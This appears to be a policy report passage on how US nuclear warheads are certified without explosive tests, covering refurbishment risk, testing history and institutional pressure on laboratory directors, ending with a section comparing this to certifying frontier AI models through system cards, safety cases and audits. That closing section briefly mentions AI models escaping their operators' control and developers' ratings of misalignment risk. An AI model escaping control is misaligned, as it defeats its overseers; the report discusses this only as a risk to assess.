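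Livermore had learned this from the W68, the warhead of the Poseidon submarine missile. The W68's explosive was decaying, so the laboratory rebuilt every warhead with a more stable explosive that it had already tried in a nuclear test during development. It also had to replace some other materials because their makers had closed. When a rebuilt warhead was then tested under extreme conditions, its yield was lower than designers had predicted. The yield was still acceptable, but in 1987 the designers couldn't say whether the new explosive, the other changes or a combination had reduced it.

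Small changes may matter more together than separately. Suppose a primary has a margin of 25 units and a refurbishment makes ten changes, each of which could shift its performance by up to 2 units. If the effects are independent, engineers can combine them by root-sum-square, which gives an uncertainty of about 6 and a confidence ratio (margin divided by uncertainty) of about 4. If all ten push in the same direction, the uncertainty is 20 and the ratio is 1.25. A second refurbishment with ten more changes would lower the ratio to 2.8 if the effects are independent, which still passes, but to 0.6 if they all push in the same direction, which fails.

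In 2009 JASON examined this worry for the warheads then in service. It found no evidence that the changes accumulated through ageing and refurbishment had increased the risk to their certification, and it expected the same methods could extend their lives for decades. In effect, JASON thought the stockpile was much closer to the first case than the second. Its finding covered the refurbishments done or planned by then, so it may not hold for every later change.

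Refurbishments such as the B61-12 keep their original pits, but the W87-1, which is to replace the W78 missile warhead, needs newly made ones. NNSA also plans a new submarine warhead, the W93. A new pit removes the uncertainty about decades of radioactive decay, but it is made by a process that no American nuclear test has checked. Livermore can compare the properties of old and new plutonium, as it did in its neutron experiment at NIF, and it can test-fire mock-ups. It has to infer from those results that a primary with the new pit would behave like those used in past nuclear tests.

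### A warhead designed to need less proof

In the 2000s the Reliable Replacement Warhead program proposed another option, replacing existing warheads with a new design. Cold War designers had got as much yield as they could from small, light warheads, which left narrow margins. If the military accepted less yield for the weight, designers could build in much larger margins, and the warhead would still work even if their calculations were further off.

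The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program*, part of the 2008 review of QMU, judged that such a warhead could in principle be certified without a test, provided it stayed "close" to designs that had already worked. Livermore's winning design started from tested primaries and raised their yield to supply more energy to drive the secondary. The reviewers wanted ratios of margin to uncertainty above about 3. They also preferred a primary that fell between two successfully tested designs to one outside that range.

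Some bombs have worked without prior tests. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without testing its design. Before the first test of the other wartime design, physicists predicted its yield to within a factor of two. That accuracy was impressive for 1945 but would be too rough to certify a modern primary, which may fail to ignite the secondary if its yield falls well short of the prediction.

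The laboratories had no agreed way to measure how close one design is to another. A change of a given size may be harmless in one direction but bring the design near a sharp drop in performance in the other. Adding plutonium, for example, raises the margin for driving the secondary but may reduce the margin for one-point safety. The National Academies thought statistical measures of distance might help, but expected the assessment to still depend heavily on expert judgement.

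The certification plan was also thin. It called for three large implosion experiments using X-rays, three using pins, and about six to ten smaller ones. The schedule assumed that all of them would succeed and made little provision for investigating an anomaly. The reviewers suggested that Livermore design an experiment that ought to behave abnormally and see whether it did. This is a more demanding check than another expected success, because even an inaccurate code could easily predict that a sturdy design will work.

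The government abandoned the programme in 2009 without building the warhead. Designers can still depart from tested designs to gain margin, accepting more uncertainty in return. This handles accumulated change better than careful copying does if margin grows faster than uncertainty. Refurbishment keeps uncertainty small by staying close to the tested designs. Nobody can show which approach gives a particular warhead the better ratio of margin to uncertainty without first estimating how much uncertainty the departure from tested designs adds.

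### What designers discovered when testing resumed in 1961

The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the closest parallel to the present one. According to Miller and colleagues, the United States entered it with 18 warhead designs and no known problems, and put seven new designs into service before it ended. When testing resumed, inspections and tests showed that four of the 24 designs then in the stockpile had problems that only more tests could resolve. Half of the ten designs deployed by 1964 developed such problems too.

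The worst case was the W52, the warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile. In 1959, the type of explosive it used detonated in two accidents at Los Alamos and killed six people. The laboratory switched to a safer explosive, checked the new design with hydrodynamic experiments and computer calculations, and was so confident in it that it did not test the warhead as soon as the moratorium ended. The W52 entered the stockpile in April 1962. When Los Alamos later tested the warhead, it produced only a fraction of its expected yield, too little to be militarily useful.

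Scientists also misjudged how much the decay of a radioactive component would affect the W45's explosion, though they could calculate how fast the component would decay. An aged W45 and an aged B43 bomb each gave half the expected yield. The same misunderstanding affected seven designs from both laboratories.

Another case from the moratorium looks more like modern stewardship. Scientists reanalysed old data on the B28 bomb and realised that its one-point safety tests had not covered the worst case. The Air Force suspended some bomber missions in Europe, and designers then used data from an earlier test to switch production to a safer design without a new explosion.

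### Kidder against Miller, Brown and Alonso

In 1987 six members of Congress asked that Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, study whether past faults proved that the stockpile needed nuclear tests, or whether inspection, non-nuclear tests and remanufacture would be enough. Livermore's director agreed, but also had George Miller, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, prepare a separate report with two colleagues. The two reports, both dated October 1987, disagree on almost everything.

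In their argument, Miller and his colleagues cited the 15 of 41 designs deployed since 1958 that had later needed nuclear tests to identify or resolve a problem. In about three quarters of those cases, they wrote, a nuclear test had revealed the problem. When each of these weapons entered service, the experts had believed that they had tested it adequately.

Kidder (1987), in *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons*, reviewed 14 of these designs and concluded that the experience had "little if any relevance" to the 1987 stockpile. He thought the existing warheads were robust enough that the country could rebuild and trust them without a proof test. His public report abridges a classified study, so his reasoning on individual weapons is harder to follow. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, an earlier reply to J. W. Rosengren, another defender of testing, gives part of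 that reasoning. It argued that the W45, W47 and W52 had not been tested adequately before they entered the stockpile.

Grouping the fifteen designs by their main problem makes the dispute easier to judge. Several had more than one.

| Main problem | Designs | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected sensitivity to radioactive ageing | W44, W45, W50, W59, B28/W49, B43, B57 | Nuclear tests of aged weapons |
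| Changes that designers could not test during the moratorium | W47, W52 | Inspection (W47), nuclear test (W52) |
| Weak or failed performance in the cold | W80, B61 | Nuclear tests |
| Yield below prediction, unexplained in 1987 | W68, W84 | Nuclear tests of production warheads |
| Part too complex to make in time | W79 | Known before deployment |
| Doubt about one-point safety | One unnamed Livermore weapon | Not disclosed |

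The record contains far fewer than fifteen separate surprises. The problems in seven designs came from the same gap in understanding, which designers closed in the 1960s. The W47 and W52 problems arose from design choices that the laboratories made during the moratorium and could not test at the time. Livermore fielded the W79 artillery shell knowing that it lacked a required capability. These ten cases support Kidder's view, because they mostly show the danger of deploying new designs with too few tests. Of the named designs, only the B61 and the W80 are still in service.

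The other cases are harder to reconcile with Kidder's argument. Los Alamos had tested the W80 repeatedly in non-nuclear experiments, including some at low temperature, and saw no sign of trouble. Just before deployment, a nuclear test at low temperature gave so little yield that the primary could not have set off the secondary. The episode shows that implosion experiments can look normal even when the nuclear stage would fail. A defender of Kidder can reply that adequate testing of a new weapon includes such a nuclear test, and that the corrected W80 then passed.

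The W68 and W84 are closest to today's problem because their yield shortfalls appeared in production warheads that differed slightly from the versions tested in development. Experienced designers predicted the yields wrongly and could not explain why. Miller and his colleagues took this as proof that rebuilt warheads need explosive tests. But the W68's yield was acceptable despite the changes, which fits Kidder's view that the designs could tolerate mistakes. These results are evidence against the claim that designers can predict a rebuilt warhead's yield exactly, but only weak evidence against the claim that the warhead would work.

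The two sides also disagreed about what adequate testing meant. Miller and his colleagues said there was "no such thing" as a thoroughly tested weapon, because budgets usually allowed fewer than ten nuclear tests of a design over its whole life. If so, Kidder was using hindsight, judging weapons badly tested only after problems appeared. Kidder's view implies that Miller and his colleagues wrongly assumed designers would keep making mistakes at the early rate.

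Kidder and Miller's group both recommended preparing to maintain the stockpile without explosive tests. Kidder wanted a funded programme that included a secure supply of the materials needed for remanufacture. Miller and his colleagues wanted better computers, implosion experiments, a fusion facility and more nuclear tests before any ban. They expected judgement to start decaying within perhaps three to five years of a ban. More than three decades later, the directors still report that they need no test, but without tests nobody can check how far their confidence is justified.

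### What one test could show

A nuclear test can be valuable as an experiment, but it is nearly worthless as a sample for estimating a warhead type's reliability. If *n* warheads of one type are tested and all work, engineers can be 95% confident that the type's reliability is at least 0.05^(1/*n*). For a single successful test, that lower bound is only 5%.

| Successful tests of one type | Reliability demonstrated with 95% confidence |
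|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Miller and his colleagues said a design usually received at most about nine tests. Demonstrating 95% reliability for each of the seven current types would take 413 tests, or 23 years at the highest annual rate of the 1980s, and by then the warheads would be much older than when the first tests were done. *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987) described a compromise that would allow an average of one reliability test a year, with a yield of up to 15 kilotons. The arsenal then had 28 designs, so each could have been tested once every 28 years on average.

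A single explosive test is best used to look for a flaw that every warhead of a type shares, not to measure the type's reliability. Suppose the directors think there is a 5% chance that a new pit has such a flaw, that the flaw would always cause failure, and that warheads without it fail 1% of the time because of individual defects. A failed test would raise the probability of a shared flaw from 5% to 84%, and a successful one would rule it out.

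A successful test is weaker evidence if the flaw appears only under some conditions. If the chosen test had a 50% chance of exposing the flaw, a success would lower the flaw's probability only from 5% to 2.6%. The W80 would probably have passed a test at room temperature, leaving its problem in the cold undiscovered. Choosing the right conditions therefore matters more than repeating a test under the same ones, but designers need a good idea of what might be wrong before they can choose.

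An explosive test with instruments gives designers more than a pass or fail result. They can compare the measured yield and the growth of the reaction with their predictions, and a mismatch can expose an error in a computer code they use for every warhead. However, one successful test would not show how far the warhead was from conditions under which its yield would drop sharply.

### The best arguments on each side

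Advocates of testing argue, with good reason, that only a full test can expose a mistake the designers do not know they are making, and better statistics can't answer that argument. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, said there was no substitute for testing the full system in any complex technology. The U.S. Senate's *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997), the record of a hearing on the test-ban treaty, quotes him and also quotes unnamed laboratory and Energy Department officials who did not know whether stewardship would be good enough. One of these officials said they had no acceptable answer to how they would recognise failure.

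James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of both Defense and Energy, told the same hearing that confidence would inevitably fall over the decades, because replacement parts would never quite match the originals and nobody could be certain that they would work the same way. He pointed out that the government had asked the laboratories how to maintain confidence without tests, but never how to maximise it. He thought the way to maximise it was to conduct periodic tests of at least 1 to 2 kilotons.

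Some of his case is now weaker. He expected that even much better computers would be unable to simulate a weapon in three dimensions, which matters because parts decay unevenly, but the laboratories now do this routinely. His low-yield tests also might have shown only that the fission reaction starts properly, not that the whole warhead delivers its yield. His point about the question put to the laboratories still holds, and present law reflects it by having the directors identify tests that might be useful even though they are unnecessary.

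Opponents of an explosive test can point to the purposes of past tests. In *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, Fetter (1992) listed motives ranging from new designs and military effects to canal building, and found little agreement about them. In *Non-Explosive Nuclear Testing*, a direct reply to Schlesinger, Schwartz (1997) counted 860 of 1,030 American tests as part of developing new weapons. The country had therefore never relied mainly on regularly exploding old warheads to check whether they still worked. But designers also learned about stockpiled weapons from tests of similar new ones, so the figure understates how much testing helped them assess the stockpile.

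The bigger objection to an explosive test is that there are alternatives. According to the National Academies, a weapon has about 6,000 components, and a test ban restricts full testing of only the nuclear subsystem. Engineers can restore that subsystem's worn parts, keep changes few and retain wide margins. *No Serious Problems*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratories' weapons work, argues that doing this depends more on engineering and production skills than on scientific research. The W68 suggests that production skill matters a great deal, but it took scientists and a nuclear test to notice the shortfall.

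Reviewers with access to secret data have so far sided with opponents of testing on the main question. In 2012 the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* found it possible to keep the stockpile safe and reliable without explosive tests into the foreseeable future. It warned that this success would be at risk without continued commitment to stewardship and the weapons plants. Resuming full tests could also help rivals. Experts told Losey in 2025 that other countries would follow the United States and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge that it already has from a much larger archive.

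On balance, the evidence favours handling ordinary ageing with repair and wide margins, and it gives little support to routine test explosions. The case for a test becomes serious if the laboratories suspect a particular fault in the nuclear package, the fault could affect every warhead of an important type, and neither archived test data nor a new non-nuclear experiment can resolve the doubt. Even then, officials have to compare a test with retiring the type or replacing its nuclear parts with a design that worked in earlier tests.

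### How long a test would take

A president who chose to test could not get an answer quickly. When tests were routine, Los Alamos redesigned the W52 warhead and successfully tested the new version within three months of the failure. At the time, the laboratory had experienced crews, instruments in production and a test site in constant use.

In its stockpile plan for fiscal 2018, NNSA estimated that it could conduct a simple test in 6 to 10 months if officials waived some of the usual requirements. NNSA would need 24 to 36 months, the same as Clinton's 1993 target, for a fully instrumented test to resolve a problem in an existing warhead, and about 60 months for a test to develop a new capability.

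NNSA's shortest preparation time is for the least useful kind of test, one with few instruments. Such a test could show a foreign government that the United States was willing to test, and might show whether a warhead worked at all. If the yield were low, designers would need detailed measurements to find the cause, and those require the detectors, cables and prepared samples that take so long to assemble. The United States has not conducted an explosive test since 1992, so none of NNSA's figures has been checked in practice since then, and few of the people who did this work are still at the laboratories.

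One explosive test might not be enough. Livermore needed a second test to evaluate and correct the W84's low yield, and five to settle the ageing problem in the W45. If a warhead failed its first test today, the military would have to rely on restrictions and other weapon types while the laboratories developed a repair and prepared to test it.

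## Political and institutional pressure on the assessments

Presidents, members of Congress and the laboratories all have something to gain or lose from what the laboratory directors report. A president who wants a test ban needs the directors to vouch for the stockpile without tests. In September 1995 Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's Energy Secretary, said that a country giving up tests for the long term had to be "in a position to declare the stockpile safe and reliable", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP 1995). The directors also have an interest in giving a good report, because they run the programme that replaced testing and a good report suggests that it works.

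Bad news in an assessment can be just as useful as good news. A director's warnings about ageing parts or missed inspections strengthen the case for a bigger budget, and doubts that old warheads can last strengthen the case for new ones, which the laboratories would design. Politicians who want to resume testing or defeat a treaty can quote the same doubts.

Pressure to play down problems or to exaggerate them makes a director's report less informative, even if nobody lies outright. Suppose a warhead type has a 10% chance of a serious problem, and the director would know about it. If he always reported problems, a clean letter would mean there wasn't one. But if he plays down 70% of them, a clean letter lowers the chance only from 10% to 7%. Now suppose he reports every real problem but also warns about 30% of sound warhead types, because warnings bring in money. A warning then raises the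 chance from 10% to only 27%. In either case, a second letter from the same director adds little, since he'd probably make the same choice for the same reason.

Laboratory directors have often said, in effect, that the stockpile needs no test now, but that its future is worrying and the laboratories need more support. This conclusion suits almost everybody, because the President can keep the moratorium and the laboratories can ask for money. The directors may well have been right, but because their conclusion is so convenient, it deserves more trust when people without their interests also reach it.

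### Who employs the directors

The laboratory directors work for contractors, not for the government. The stationery of Hunter's (2010) letter to Congress, *Response to Request Regarding JASON Report on Life Extension Options*, described Sandia as operated for NNSA "by Sandia Corporation". Hunter was both president of that company and director of the laboratories.

This arrangement gives a director some independence from the politicians he advises, because no official is directly his boss. But his company depends on NNSA for its contract, and NNSA's annual grade of the company's work helps determine its fee. A director who embarrassed the agency could therefore cost his employer money.

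How serious this pressure is depends on what NNSA rewards. In fiscal 2007, for example, NNSA credited Livermore with applying QMU more consistently, which a laboratory can do whatever it finds about the warheads. It would be much more worrying if NNSA rewarded laboratories for finding the warheads reliable.

Outsiders have not always been able to see which kind of reward NNSA was giving. According to *Lab Performance Reports Withheld* (Fleck, 2009), NNSA told the Albuquerque Journal in December 2009 that it would withhold the laboratories' yearly evaluations as a matter of policy. NNSA had previously given the newspaper redacted copies. The suspicion that fees influence the annual letters is an inference from these incentives. To prove it, a critic would have to show that a director changed a technical judgement to protect a fee.

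### How the law protects a director's advice

Congress has given the directors some protection against officials who dislike their conclusions. The best known is the rule that the secretaries must send the annual letters to the President "without change". In November 1997, Congress passed another provision, which protects the advice that directors give the President and Congress about the safety, security and reliability of the stockpile. This provision is now section 6126 of title 10, according to the editorial notes in the U.S. Code.

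A third law covers critical difficulties that arise between annual letters. Since 1996 the head of a weapons laboratory or production plant has had to report such a difficulty to the responsible official, now NNSA's administrator, as soon as practicable after discovering it. Under the U.S. Code, the administrator then has 10 days to send the report, with any comments, to the President, the two secretaries and the congressional defence committees. The report must also accompany that year's annual assessment. Congress added the fixed deadline and made the President a recipient in 1997.

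A director who found a critical fault in October would therefore have to report it then, but could still leave a lesser fault for the annual letter.

These laws protect what a director has decided to report. They can't help much if he leaves out a doubt because he expects his superiors to resent it, and they can't stop a politician from quoting his report selectively.

The rules on testing may make it slightly easier for an unsure director to report that no test is needed, because officials have to justify their answer only if they call a test necessary. Congress had a good reason to require an explanation before a nuclear explosion, but the requirement gives a director more to write and more people to persuade if he reports that a test is needed.

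### The directors' assurance in 1995

When Clinton (1995) announced his zero-yield policy, he cited the directors' assurance that they could maintain the deterrent without tests. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that his decision ended months of "bickering" inside the administration. Until then, the United States had supported allowing hydronuclear experiments, with yields of about four pounds of TNT.

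Diplomacy seems to have mattered a great deal in Clinton's choice of zero yield. In 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were deciding whether to extend it, and countries without nuclear weapons wanted to know when testing would stop. In *Siegfried Hecker's Interview Part 3*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, the former Los Alamos director recalled that American officials working on the extension were "taking a lot of flak", and he thought this might have influenced Clinton. A laboratory director of the time later wrote that Clinton had accepted that very small tests might have technical benefits, but had decided that American leadership against the spread of nuclear weapons mattered more.

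The same director said the administration obtained his assurance during the final deliberations, when Charles Curtis, the acting deputy secretary of energy, asked whether he would endorse the sentence in which President Clinton claimed to have it. The director agreed, but with a proviso. Clinton's sentence contained no proviso, although the safeguards he announced with it allowed for the possibility that stewardship would fail.

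This is documented influence on how the government presented a director's advice. He was asked to approve a finished sentence, which is different from being asked what he thought, because refusing would have meant contradicting the President just before a major announcement. He may still have agreed with the sentence. He put his condition to Curtis and later described the exchange in writing, which suggests he felt fairly free to speak.

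On 25 September, 45 days after the announcement, Clinton promised to keep all three weapons laboratories. He said it would be easy to destroy such laboratories through "severe budget cuts or senseless closures" and that his administration would not do so. His decision drew partly on a review of the laboratories run by three federal agencies, and a government that gives up testing needs people who can assess warheads without it. The timing is also consistent with a bargain in which the directors gave their assurance in exchange for keeping their laboratories, but the two announcements would probably have looked much the same without one.

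The government also had technical advice from people who didn't run the laboratories. On 3 August JASON completed *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), a study of each weapon type due to stay in the stockpile. It examined whether further underground tests at various yields would add significantly to confidence in those weapons. Sidney Drell, who chaired the study, had already shown he was willing to deliver bad news when he led the 1990 panel that criticised the safety of several warheads.

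### The treaty debate of 1999

In October 1999, six days before the Senate voted on the test-ban treaty, the directors of all three laboratories testified to the Armed Services Committee on whether stewardship could verify the stockpile's safety and reliability under the treaty. They were listed on the same panel as Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, whose administration wanted the Senate to approve the treaty (Senate Armed Services Committee, 1999).

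USIA (1999), the government's information agency, described the directors as cautiously optimistic about the programme but reported that all three worried about losing experienced scientists to retirement. A senator speaking against the treaty drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the hearings. In the Congressional Record, he endorsed the New York Times headline "Experts Say Test Ban Could Impair Nuclear Arms Safety."

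Both readings could be fair, because the directors report each year on whether the country needs a test now, while the senators deciding on a permanent treaty also had to consider whether it would need one later. If there were a 1% chance each year of a problem that only a test could resolve, a director could be 99% confident that no test would be needed this year, yet the chance of needing at least one over the next 30 years would be about 26%. The annual figure is a good reason not to test, but the 30-year figure might make senators hesitate to accept a permanent ban. They should also consider that the treaty lets a country withdraw.

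Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, opposed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty but saw "no technical urgency" to resume testing, according to International Information Programs, a government news service. Other opponents said they supported the testing moratorium even though they had voted against making it binding.

The treaty needed 67 votes and received 48, with 51 against. Opponents clearly used the directors' testimony, but it is harder to show that it changed the result. The vote closely followed party lines, with only four Republicans in favour. Even if the directors had endorsed the treaty enthusiastically, its supporters would have had trouble finding another 19 votes.

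The episode is evidence that directors don't simply repeat what an administration wants. They expressed their doubts in front of the Energy Secretary, days before a vote that the President hoped to win. According to the record published by the U.S. Senate, Livermore's director Bruce Tarter had given senators an awkward document for an administration promoting a test ban at a hearing on the same subject two years earlier. It was the 1987 report in which George Miller and his colleagues argued that the stockpile needed nuclear tests. But the directors' warning about retiring scientists was also an argument for hiring new ones, so their testimony is stronger evidence of their independence from the White House than of their independence from their own laboratories' interests.

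### The 2010 letters on JASON's study

Supporters and opponents of replacement warheads argued over JASON's 2009 study of life extension programmes. In the study's public summary, JASON said it expected existing methods to keep warheads in service for decades. Hans Kristensen and Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists thought the summary contradicted the case for replacement warheads, and called it an "unambiguous rejection" of claims by NNSA, the laboratories, the Defense Secretary and Strategic Command.

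The administration was divided over how to present the study. On 19 November 2009 an NNSA spokesman complained that parts of the summary gave a different impression when read without the classified report. The next day another official told Arms Control Today, for its article *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*, that the study was further evidence for maintaining the arsenal without tests. "The burden of proof is now on CTBT skeptics", the official said, referring to the test-ban treaty.

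Representative Michael Turner, the senior Republican on the House subcommittee that had requested the study, then wrote to the three directors to ask for their views. He said he was concerned about how some people were interpreting the findings. He received their replies in January 2010 and released them on 25 March, shortly before a hearing on the nuclear budget, according to the press release reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group (2010).

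*Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary* (Lugo, 2010) described the replies. Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos generally agreed with JASON but thought people had misinterpreted some findings. He also warned that learning more about the warheads would not necessarily increase confidence in them, since nobody can know in advance what the research will reveal. George Miller, by then the director of Livermore, wrote that without the classified discussion the findings "understate, in my view, the challenges and risks".

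In Hunter's full letter, the technical objection is hard to separate from institutional interest. His main complaint was that JASON had studied only the nuclear explosive package but stated its findings as if they covered the whole warhead. He wrote that ageing and design changes did accumulate in the non-nuclear parts and reduced confidence. He didn't believe the stockpile could last for decades unless modern components replaced the obsolete ones.

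Hunter also questioned what JASON's reassurance meant. JASON had referred to risks to "certification", which he took to imply meeting specified requirements. But the study noted that the government had relaxed some requirements to fit what existing weapons could do, a practice Hunter considered unsustainable. If officials lower a requirement until a warhead meets it, the warhead can stay certified while becoming less useful to the military.

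Hunter's remedy was to develop new non-nuclear components, which Sandia designs. He also called for immediate investment in technology for refurbishing the B61 bomb. The Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* argued that the letters showed an "underlying institutional motivation to secure additional resources".

That motive is plausible, but it doesn't make Hunter wrong. Readers can check his objection about scope by looking at which parts JASON studied. His views on surveillance have even better support. Physics Today's *JASON advisers say nuclear arsenal is good to go for decades* reported JASON's finding that the inspection programme was "becoming inadequate", and the Energy Department's auditors had documented inspection backlogs years before. Neither group would gain much from a larger Sandia budget. Hunter's claim that only modern components could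 sustain the stockpile rests much more on Sandia's judgement, so a cautious reader would want an outside review of it.

Miller had been warning about small changes in rebuilt warheads since 1987, when the country still conducted nuclear tests, so he didn't invent his 2010 concern for that year's budget. But he already worked for a weapons laboratory in 1987, so the earlier warnings don't rule out institutional interest.

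In its next budget the administration requested $7 billion for NNSA's weapons work, almost 10% more than the previous year. The directors' letters probably had little effect on the request, since they had written only in January and a federal budget takes months to prepare. By April the directors sounded more satisfied. In a joint statement on the administration's new nuclear policy, they said that a programme without nuclear tests could manage the stockpile with "an acceptable level of risk", provided they could consider every method of extending a warhead's life.

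Ten former laboratory directors raised concerns about the policy's preference for refurbishing or reusing old components over building replacements. The serving directors, however, told Congress in July that they were comfortable with the policy, Kramer (2010) reported in *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work*. Anastasio said that laboratory managers had "both the authority and the responsibility" to replace ageing weapon parts.

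The disagreement could mean that contract pressure made the serving directors too optimistic, since the former directors no longer had a contract to protect. It could also mean that the serving directors better understood how officials would apply the policy. NNSA's administrator, D'Agostino, had told Congress that the serving directors should study every option. He also quoted a policy report under which their recommendations were to rest "solely on their best technical assessments". The former directors may also have kept habits from an era when designers could replace a warhead and test the new one.

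### The money behind New START

Later in 2010, the Obama administration needed Republican votes for New START, a treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Senator Jon Kyl, the lead Republican negotiator, insisted on a large programme to modernise the nuclear complex. In May the administration had sent Congress an $80 billion ten-year plan. In November it raised this to $85 billion and added $600 million to its fiscal 2012 request, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

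Two senators who supported the treaty, John Kerry and Richard Lugar, then asked the directors whether the money was enough. Ploughshares' *Powell, Kissinger, Shultz, Baker and Eagleburger Endorse New START* quotes a report that they asked on a Tuesday, apparently 30 November. The directors replied on 1 December. They were "very pleased" with the revised plan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Budget More Than Enough to Maintain Arsenal and Modernize Complex*. They thought it would sustain the deterrent within the treaty's limit "with adequate confidence and acceptable risk".

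Supporters of this letter hoped it would win over Kyl or, failing him, other Republicans. On 20 December President Obama wrote to Senator Lamar Alexander, who had asked about modernisation funding and expressed support for New START. Obama listed the spending increases in his letter, which the Congressional Record (2010) reproduces. The Senate approved the treaty two days later.

The directors complained in January and declared themselves satisfied in December, once the money had arrived, but they were answering different questions. In January they were commenting on JASON's description of the risks, and in December on whether a particular budget would let them manage those risks. A director could honestly give both answers. To show that the money had changed the technical assessment, a critic would need to find a warhead whose condition the directors described differently before and after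 the increase, and those descriptions are classified.

The directors' statement in the letter that they were "very pleased" is weaker evidence about the budget than it might seem, because laboratory directors are unlikely to object to a plan that increases their own funding. Their statement about the limit of 1,550 warheads is more informative, because they could have refused to endorse the limit without giving up the money.

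Turner's request and Kerry and Lugar's request both came from politicians with a position on nuclear policy, who chose what to ask and when. The directors may have answered accurately both times, but someone who read only Turner's letters would have worried about the stockpile, while someone who read only the December letter would have been reassured.

### A testing order without a technical reason

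President Trump's order of October 2025 departed from the usual practice of basing testing policy on the assessments. Clinton had relied on the directors' confidence to justify giving up tests. Trump announced that he wanted tests "because of other countries' testing programs", according to the text Lewis and Stein read on their podcast. He mentioned no fault in any American warhead.

Vice President Vance later suggested a technical reason for testing, saying that the country sometimes had to test its arsenal to make sure it worked, but he added that "we know that it does work properly". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department would work with the Energy Department on "resuming testing" and that this would make nuclear conflict less likely.

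On 24 March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior official for arms control, told senators that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out full underground explosions, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. DiNanno accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests, with Chinese yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT, and said that not testing put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Both countries deny the accusation, and some experts have challenged it.

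If the accusation is true, Russia or China may be learning things about nuclear weapons that the United States is not. That could be a reason to test, but it isn't evidence that an American warhead has become less reliable. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada, where the tests would take place, told DiNanno that the government confirms the stockpile's capabilities every year without explosive tests.

In May Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the laboratory leaders and the commander of Strategic Command had again vouched for the stockpile on the basis of non-explosive tests, but that there might be "other reasons" for the President to order a nuclear test. TASS, which is owned by the Russian state, an interested party, described those reasons as political. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, supported Wright's technical conclusion, saying that his agency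 runs more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year and that adversaries had "no question about how well our weapons work". He also told senators that the President should decide the geopolitical and political side of the question. According to TASS, Williams had recently said that he opposed resuming American nuclear weapons tests and was ready to advise the White House against it.

Wright's testimony is good evidence that the order had not led officials to claim a technical need for tests, but weaker evidence that the directors had resisted pressure. The directors usually sign their letters around the end of September, so if they kept to that schedule in 2025, they finished before Trump issued his order. The first letters prepared entirely under the order are due by 1 December 2026.

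If one of those letters called a test necessary, the President and Congress could compare the required explanation with the previous year's letter and ask what had changed in the warhead. A director who wanted to please the White House could more easily add to his list of tests that "might have value" than call a test necessary. A longer list could reflect a real scientific opportunity, but officials could also cite it to support a test they wanted for political reasons. The lists are secret, so the public could not tell which was the case.

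## What the nuclear practice offers for certifying AI systems

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, face a problem similar to the laboratory directors'. They have to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its operators' control, but they can't find out by letting one happen. Like the directors, they rely on lesser tests and on arguments about what those tests show. But they have only done this for a few years, mostly under rules they wrote themselves.

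### How AI developers justify their decisions

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing their tests and their conclusions about risk. They often state these conclusions in words, not numbers. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic put the overall risk from misalignment (a model acting in ways its developers did not intend) at "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview".

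A safety case adds an explicit argument to the test results. The 2024 paper *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it can be trusted despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it fails once a model becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

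OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines covered only this stage of training, not the use of finished models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before its release to customers.

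In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found significant limitations in the safety cases that AI researchers have written so far.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, if that is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York also regulate frontier developers but do not require audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

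Several papers compare AI with nuclear technology. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is about whether states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. *Taking control* (2023) proposes numerical risk limits like those for nuclear reactors, but concedes that AI experts don't know how to show that a system is safe. The closest to warhead certification is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal that would treat AI as the government already treats nuclear materials and weapons systems, with a common scale of hazards and federal examiners inside the companies. None of these works compares AI assessment with the annual assessment of warheads, so the comparison below is this report's own.

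### Which parts of the annual assessment could carry over

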